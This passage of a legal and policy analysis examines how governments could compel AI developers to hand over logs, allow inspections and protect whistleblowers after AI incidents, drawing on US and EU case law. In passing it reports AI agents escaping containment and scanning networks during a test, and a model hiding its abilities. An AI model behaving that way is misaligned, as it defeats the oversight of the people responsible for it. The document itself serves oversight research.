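European courts also review demands for information. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), a competition law case, the Court of Justice annulled a long list of questions to a cement company because the Commission had explained its reasons too vaguely. When the Commission asks an AI developer for logs, it should describe the suspected incident specifically, even if it is in a hurry, because a vague request would give the developer a good reason to challenge it.

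### Can a company keep inspectors out?

The main American precedent on inspections is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the rule by 5 votes to 4, holding that owners must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they face a penalty for refusing.

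The Court recognised an exception for closely regulated industries, but said it had applied this to only four: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Frontier AI is far less regulated than any of these, so a court would be unlikely to add it now, though a detailed federal licensing system could change that.

The AI Kill Switch Act's clause on inspections after a stop order may be vulnerable under *Patel* because it does not provide for review before inspectors arrive. The company could appeal the stop order itself, but the order would stay in force during the appeal. Congress could reduce the risk by letting a judge hear objections to an inspection within a day or two.

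Officials can act without this review in urgent circumstances, such as when waiting would endanger lives or let someone destroy evidence. If an AI agent were still inside a hospital's network and its developer refused to identify the computers running it, officials would have a strong case for entering immediately. The case would be much weaker a week after the agent had stopped. The exception only removes the need for prior review, so officials would still need a law that allowed them to inspect. They could also do little with encrypted servers if the staff would not help.

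*Patel* suggests a good compromise. The Court said that an officer who suspects a hotel owner will tamper with the register can guard it until a hearing. For AI, the equivalent would be an order to preserve logs and weights immediately, followed by a quick hearing on whether officials may read them. Keeping the files for a few more days would do the developer little harm, and officials could argue their case in court without risking the loss of evidence.

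### What can staff refuse to answer?

Investigators of the July attack would want to know why OpenAI's on-call staff advised, after an alert in June, that a cybersecurity test did not have to stop. The staff might have to answer, depending on the country and the risk of prosecution.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people, but not companies, refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a man who ran two companies argued that he would incriminate himself by handing over their records. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that he held the records on the companies' behalf and had to produce them. Prosecutors could use the records against him but could not tell a jury that he had personally supplied them.

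A head of security at an AI company would therefore have to produce the company's incident notes, even if they showed that he or she had ignored a warning, but could refuse to explain them if the explanation might be incriminating. Under *Curcio v. United States* (1957), someone in that position can also refuse to say where missing records are. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether *Braswell* applies to people who have left the company and kept copies of its documents.

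Fear of dismissal or embarrassment is not a valid reason to refuse to answer. An engineer who misjudged an alert in good faith has probably committed no crime. But hacking and lying to federal investigators are crimes, so a cautious lawyer might advise the engineer to say nothing until the facts were clearer. Many witnesses might stay silent in the first days of a crisis, when their knowledge would be most useful.

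Federal officials can overcome a refusal by granting immunity, with the attorney general's approval. The witness must then answer, but prosecutors cannot use the answers, or any evidence derived from them, against the witness in a criminal case. Immunity can make it very difficult to prosecute the witness later. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under immunity, and an appeals court later overturned his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

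EU law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company supply facts and documents, even damaging ones, but cannot make it admit to an infringement that the Commission has to prove. *Orkem* was a competition case, and the AI Act's implementing rules do not mention self-incrimination, but the courts would probably apply the same principle. The Commission could ask OpenAI when its staff received the June alert and what they did next, but it probably could not make the company say whether it had failed to reduce a systemic risk.

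Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. Consob, Italy's financial markets regulator, fined a man known in court documents as DB €50,000 for failing to cooperate with an insider-trading investigation. He had repeatedly postponed a hearing and then declined to answer questions. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice held that people can stay silent if their answers could expose them to prosecution or to an administrative penalty that is criminal in nature. They cannot use this right to avoid a hearing or delay an investigation. The ruling would matter most if national police or prosecutors questioned a developer's staff, because the AI Act does not empower the Commission to interview them.

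### Investigations run by lawyers

After a serious incident, a company's lawyers often take charge of the internal investigation, partly so that legal privilege protects the results. Privilege may protect the work CrowdStrike did for OpenAI's outside lawyers after the July attack. It exists so that clients can speak honestly to their lawyers, but in a crisis it could hide the best available explanation of what went wrong.

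In American law, attorney-client privilege protects what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected questionnaires that a drug company's lawyers had sent to managers about payments to foreign officials, but the government could still question the same employees. Similarly, an AI developer cannot make an agent's transcripts or its monitoring alerts privileged by sending them to a lawyer.

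Technical reports are harder to classify, and courts have reached different results after data breaches. After hackers stole customers' card details, the retailer Target ran an ordinary investigation and a second one to help its lawyers prepare for lawsuits. In 2015 a federal court let Target withhold most of the material from the second investigation. In 2020 another court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report, because the bank would have needed a very similar report even if nobody had sued.

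An AI developer also needs to know why its agent escaped, whether or not it expects a lawsuit, so the Capital One ruling might apply to its technical report. But investigators should not rely on winning that argument. They can demand the raw records and do their own analysis while a judge decides whether they may see the company's report.

Privilege can also discourage a company that wants to help. If the company gives officials a privileged report, it may lose the right to withhold the report from people who sue it. The Department of Justice guide describes a Missouri court's ruling that giving documents to an agency was only a limited waiver, but most federal appeals courts have rejected that approach. Neither House bill addresses the problem, although Congress could solve it with a sentence stating that disclosure to officials does not waive privilege.

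Privilege is narrower in Europe. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), another competition case, the Court of Justice refused to protect a company's emails with its in-house lawyer. Earlier case law had limited the protection to independent lawyers qualified in Europe. If the same rules apply under the AI Act, the Commission might be able to obtain the legal advice an American developer received from its in-house lawyers or its San Francisco law firm, even though that advice would be privileged in the United States.

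### Staff who come forward

A confidentiality agreement does not let employees ignore a valid subpoena, but it may discourage them from volunteering information. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms. Someone who had signed one of these agreements might have hesitated to call a regulator, even if no court would have enforced the agreement.

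The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. However, an AI system can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. An engineer who saw an unreleased model hiding its abilities might not be able to identify a violation to report.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But this part of the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not protect a network engineer who noticed strange traffic, or a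 contractor who built the test environment. The danger must also be severe enough to risk 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In June 2026, someone at OpenAI who knew only that agents were scanning an internal network might have struggled to show that.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people, including contractors. It would cover reports about security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and about failures to respond to a substantial danger. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act protects whistleblowers, so officials using the powers in either act would have to rely on other laws to protect the people best able to tell them what to request.

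The EU's general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act and covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. Whistleblowers need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach that the directive covers. This could help someone who reports on an unreleased prototype, because they would not have to settle the dispute over whether the AI Act applies to such systems. The Act's protection of trade secrets is also subject to exceptions in another directive, one of which allows people to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

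### Should people who explain a failure get immunity?

Air accident investigators try to find causes without assigning blame. In the United States, people suing over a crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

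A similar promise could help investigators understand an AI incident. Only OpenAI's staff could explain whether they had misunderstood the June alert, were used to false alarms, or felt pressure to finish the test. Those explanations call for different remedies. Staff would be more likely to answer honestly if their answers could not end their careers or send them to prison.

One objection to immunity is that it weakens accountability. A company could rush to report its worst conduct to make that conduct harder to punish, and executives could present a reckless decision as an honest mistake. Aviation is also an imperfect comparison. Crash investigators can check a pilot's account against wreckage, flight recorders and decades of experience. An AI developer owns most of the evidence about its own failure, so investigators would find it harder to tell when a protected witness was lying.

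Congress has already tried a compromise for cyberattacks. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure provides for companies to report serious attacks to Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. The law keeps the reports out of public records, preserves legal privilege, and largely prevents regulators from punishing a company on the basis of its report alone. A company that doesn't report can lose these protections, and if the agency has to issue a subpoena, it can pass the answers to prosecutors and regulators.

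Lawmakers could adapt this for AI by protecting what people say in safety interviews while leaving logs, weights and existing documents available for prosecutions. Anyone who lied, destroyed evidence or deliberately failed to report an incident would lose the protection. Prosecution would still be harder, because prosecutors might need the same engineers to explain the logs and would have to show that their case did not come from the protected interviews.

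The promise would also be more credible if the investigators had no power to punish. An engineer might reasonably doubt that an official who can fine the company will disregard what the engineer said in a confidential interview. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot fine an airline, but the European Commission both investigates and fines AI developers, and Homeland Security would do the same under the AI Kill Switch Act.

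## Should these powers exist only in a crisis?

A government should be able to question AI developers at all times, because it may need the answers to discover that a crisis has begun. More intrusive steps, such as taking transcripts or inspecting a company's systems, can wait until officials suspect a particular incident. The European Commission already has permanent powers over general-purpose models. Laws for other industries offer three designs: investigators who are always on duty, demands that become lawful only after officials formally declare a crisis, and requests that officials can follow with a subpoena.

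### Investigators who are always on duty

The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an American air accident without anyone declaring an emergency. The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section lets its staff enter the site and do anything necessary to investigate, once they show their credentials and a written notice. They can also inspect related records, processes and facilities during reasonable hours. Other sections let the board test aircraft parts and subpoena witnesses.

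Even these powers depend on what a company has kept. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed and refitted the panel the previous September. Boeing took two months to tell the board who they were, and did so only on the day the board's chair complained to a Senate committee. Boeing could find no written record of the work, and it kept security video for only 30 days, so the footage was gone before the accident. The plane's cockpit voice recorder held two hours of sound and had recorded over the blowout. Congress has since required new airliners to carry 25-hour recorders, and it could set a similar minimum for AI logs.

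The board also relies on the companies it investigates for expertise. It invites the manufacturer and the airline to contribute engineers, but not lawyers or insurers. An AI investigator would need similar help, since METR and Redwood's researchers needed OpenAI's staff to explain the company's data. The board can discipline a company that abuses this role. After Boeing gave journalists unpublished details about Flight 1282, the board cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation.

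The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further by stationing resident inspectors at power plants. Its regulations require plants to give inspectors free office space and the same access as regular employees, and forbid plant staff from warning colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC also limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, so that inspectors don't become too close to the people they oversee.

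Being on site does not guarantee that inspectors will notice a problem. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining, before workers found the hole in March 2002. The Government Accountability Office later concluded that NRC staff knew of signs of corrosion but did not recognise their importance. The plant's operator had also given the NRC false information. An inspector at OpenAI in June 2026 could have misjudged the network-scanning alert, as the company's own on-call staff did.

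Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can make an online service run a test and let officials watch the results remotely in real time. Neither section 705 of the Defense Production Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act expressly lets officials order a new test. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice, which is too long when an AI agent has escaped human control but reasonable for checking whether a fix works.

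Ofcom has had trouble enforcing even written requests against foreign companies. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer two requests. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court, and it refused to pay. A company that ignores a foreign regulator's written requests would probably also ignore its order to run a live test.

### Powers that begin with a declaration

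The European Chips Act of 2023 gives the Commission a power, available only in a crisis, to demand information from chip companies. If a serious shortage of semiconductors threatens the EU, the Commission can propose a "crisis stage", but only the Council, which represents the member states, can activate it. The Commission can then require companies to disclose their production capacity and current disruptions, and can fine them up to €300,000 for withholding or falsifying information. It may request only what is necessary. In normal times the Commission relies mainly on public data and voluntary answers.

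This design protects companies from routine demands and makes elected governments responsible for activating the crisis stage, but they may never do so. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The EU did not activate the crisis stage. The dispute was largely diplomatic, so forcing companies to provide data might not have resolved it, but officials got no practice in using the power.

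A declaration would be even harder to obtain for AI. Governments can tell there is a chip shortage when factories sit idle, but they might need a developer's logs to tell whether there is an AI crisis.

### A request, then a subpoena

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 offers a compromise. It calls for companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. It also creates a permanent power, but officials can use it only against a company that seems to have failed to report an incident.

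The U.S. Code sets out what happens if a company does not report:

1. CISA's director has reason to believe, from news coverage or information the government already holds, that the company has had an unreported incident, and asks it for information.
2. If the company has not given an adequate answer after 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena. Nobody else at the agency can do so.
3. If the company still refuses, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

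Companies have a good reason to answer at the first step, because they then keep the legal protections of a company that reported on time.

The main weakness of the subpoena clause is that it applies only when a company fails to file a required report. A company that filed a complete but uninformative report would have met its duty, so officials could not use the clause to demand its logs. OpenAI and Anthropic had both given the European Commission documents before the Commission decided it needed more. An AI law should therefore also allow a subpoena when a report leaves important questions unanswered.

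CISA has not been able to use the subpoena because the duty to report does not begin until the agency finishes a rule. President Biden signed the law in March 2022. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that Congress gave the agency two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to complete it. CISA missed the final deadline in October 2025. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports that a funding lapse then delayed public meetings until June 2026. The rule was still under review at the White House on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). More than four and a half years after the law passed, only federal civilian agencies had to report.

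The main disputes are over who must report and what counts as an incident. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) explains that CISA's proposed rule would cover almost all organisations in 16 sectors except small businesses. Some participants in the public meetings warned that it would flood the agency with trivial reports. A law for a handful of frontier developers would provoke fewer arguments about coverage. Even so, to avoid the same delay, Congress could write the definitions and deadlines into the law and set a fixed date for the power to take effect.

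The next table applies each design to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI connected to its own agents on 20 July 2026. It assumes that OpenAI volunteered no information to the authorities.

| Design | What officials need first | Earliest realistic demand for OpenAI's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspector | Nothing | 27 June, if the inspector had understood the network-scanning alert |
| Accident investigator | An accident with a known connection to the company | 20 July, if Hugging Face had told officials what it knew |
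| Crisis-only demand | A vote by governments | After governments had agreed that the attack was a crisis |
| Request, then subpoena | A missed report on 23 July and 72 hours without an adequate answer | About 26 July |

If the company deleted logs after 30 days, a subpoena issued on 26 July would leave officials one day to save the logs dated 27 June, and a court challenge could easily take that long. The subpoena should therefore also require the company to preserve records.

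### The case for permanent powers

An agency has to notice a threat, pass the warning to someone senior and respond in time, and it can fail at any of these steps. Wasil and colleagues describe a junior official who receives a worrying report about a model but does not know whom to tell. A senior official might then dismiss the warning, not seeing why a model that speeds up AI research could threaten national security. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with developers' staff, written plans with contact details, and regular drills, none of which a government can organise on the first day of a crisis.

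Regular contact would also teach officials how AI systems normally behave. An official who had read many transcripts of cybersecurity tests could better judge whether an agent scanning a company's network was common or unprecedented. The Davis-Besse inspectors show that familiarity is not enough, but officials without it would find such judgments even harder.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate later. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. An agency that starts only when the danger is obvious will make worse decisions and handle companies' secrets less safely, so developers also benefit if officials get early practice. Hiring has been slow at CISA, the agency that would investigate frontier developers under the AI Kill Switch Act. In September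 2026 it was still trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

Winter and Bullock also argue that routine reporting places very little burden on companies. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. This is a strong argument for reports, but it doesn't apply to resident inspectors, who would take up staff time and see far more sensitive material.

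Their claim that better-informed governments respond less heavy-handedly is harder to assess. In June the government restricted Anthropic's new model even though officials had seen it before its release. In such a case, general familiarity probably helps less than quick access to the records that would show whether anyone had used the bypass to do harm.

The Institute for Law & AI, where Winter is director, has asked for something close to the air-accident model. Mackenzie Arnold, its managing director of US policy, called voluntary reports insufficient at an event on 24 August. By then, Meta and Britain's AISI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing containment failures. Arnold proposed that mandatory incident reporting, with the ability to investigate serious incidents, be in place before the next major incident (LawAI 2026). The power would exist permanently, but investigators could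 use it only after an incident.

### The case for confining them

If these powers were permanent, officials could come to use them for routine surveillance. People tell chatbots about their health, legal troubles and politics, and an agency with a standing right to read chat logs might search them for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Limiting officials to records of a company's own tests would remove much of this risk, but investigators would still need to read some private conversations to learn how customers misused a model.

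Government archives are also targets for theft. Hackers broke into CISA's own systems in January 2024, including one that held security plans and vulnerability assessments for high-risk chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data, but it still held those documents six months after its authority to inspect the plants had lapsed. Fein and colleagues report that participants at the 2026 meetings on cyber reporting warned of the same danger in collecting details of many companies' unrepaired weaknesses in one place. An archive of AI agents' transcripts containing working attack methods would be at least as attractive to hackers.

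Kevin Frazier, a critic of using the Defense Production Act to vet models, warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that fear of AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Many emergency powers in American law already give the executive almost unlimited discretion, according to the law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). A president can declare a national emergency by proclamation, and Congress can usually end it only by passing a law, which the president may veto. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it in 2025.

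These warnings are also a reason not to limit these powers to crises. If officials had to declare an emergency before they could request a log, they would have a reason to declare one whenever they wanted information, and the declaration might also give them other powers. An ordinary investigative power, limited to a suspected incident, would let them request the log without declaring an emergency.

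### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials can also use security powers to pressure a company that disagrees with them. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. HSF Kramer reported that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, according to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

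The appeals court treated a developer's ability to update and control its models as a risk, and an AI inspector would learn in detail how a developer does both. Officials could cite those details to justify another designation. A developer that feared this would answer every question as narrowly as it could. However, neither of the earlier designations was a power to obtain information, and neither ruling concerned officials misusing what they had learned from an inspection.

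The California ruling is encouraging because it shows that a court will examine officials' motives even when they invoke national security, but the appeals ruling means a company cannot rely on winning. Limiting information powers to declared emergencies would not have prevented the dispute, because the Pentagon did not need one to make its designations. Separating the investigators from officials who buy AI or can punish its developers would help more. The FRONTIER Act would instead send incident reports to the Commerce Department, which issued the export order against Anthropic in June.

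### Which safeguards would help?

Written reasons take the least time to provide. Officials could name the suspected incident, the records they want and the connection between the two on one page. In an urgent case, they could telephone first and send the page within a day. Anthropic says the government's letter in June lacked such details. An official acting in bad faith can still invent a plausible reason, but a judge can compare it with the evidence.

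A narrow law should limit how officials use information as well as what they collect. Under the cyber-incident law, federal agencies may use reports only for listed purposes, such as improving cybersecurity, responding to a specific threat of death or serious harm, and prosecuting crimes connected to the incident. An AI law could also forbid the use of safety information in decisions about government contracts. The Pentagon might reasonably object to that ban if an inspector had found a real danger in software it was about to buy, so the law could let it request that finding separately, with written reasons.

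**Expiry dates** suit emergency declarations better than investigations. The Cato Institute proposed in 2022 that national emergencies end within about 20 days, or 90 days under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, unless Congress approves them. This would make it harder for a president to keep an emergency going by default. But the NTSB took more than 17 months to reach its conclusions about Flight 1282, and OpenAI took five weeks to publish a technical report on its own agents. A law could let officials make new demands for only a few weeks, unless they justified an extension, but allow them to keep studying the evidence they already had.

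Putting an expiry date on the law itself is riskier. Congress let CISA's authority over chemical plants lapse in July 2023, and inspections stopped. If an AI law had an expiry date, a company under investigation could try to delay until it lapsed. Congress could instead require a public review every few years, with the power continuing unless Congress voted to end it.

**Court review** is already normal for this kind of power. An older study by the U.S. Department of Justice counted about 335 powers to issue administrative subpoenas and found that the courts enforced all of them. Permanent information powers are therefore not unusual in American law. In an exchange on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, the legal scholars Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos treat active courts, strong institutional checks and clear end dates as conditions for accepting emergency measures. But judges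 can review only the disputes that reach them, and Anthropic did not sue over the June order.

**Deleting data** would reduce the damage from a leak, but it could also remove the baseline officials need to compare this year's tests with last year's. They could keep test scores, short incident summaries and descriptions of ordinary behaviour, and delete full transcripts and private conversations when an investigation and any related court case end. The same deadline should apply even if the agency loses its authority, so that it does not keep sensitive files for a programme that no longer exists.

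**Reports to the legislature** would show whether officials were using a power too often or not at all. The U.S. Code requires CISA's director to tell Congress each year how many requests and subpoenas the agency has issued and how many cases it has sent to the attorney general. The director must also publish a version that does not identify victims. Such a count would have missed the June episode, when officials gained access to Anthropic's future models without issuing a subpoena. An AI law could also require officials to report any access a company grants while the government is restricting its products or threatening to do so.
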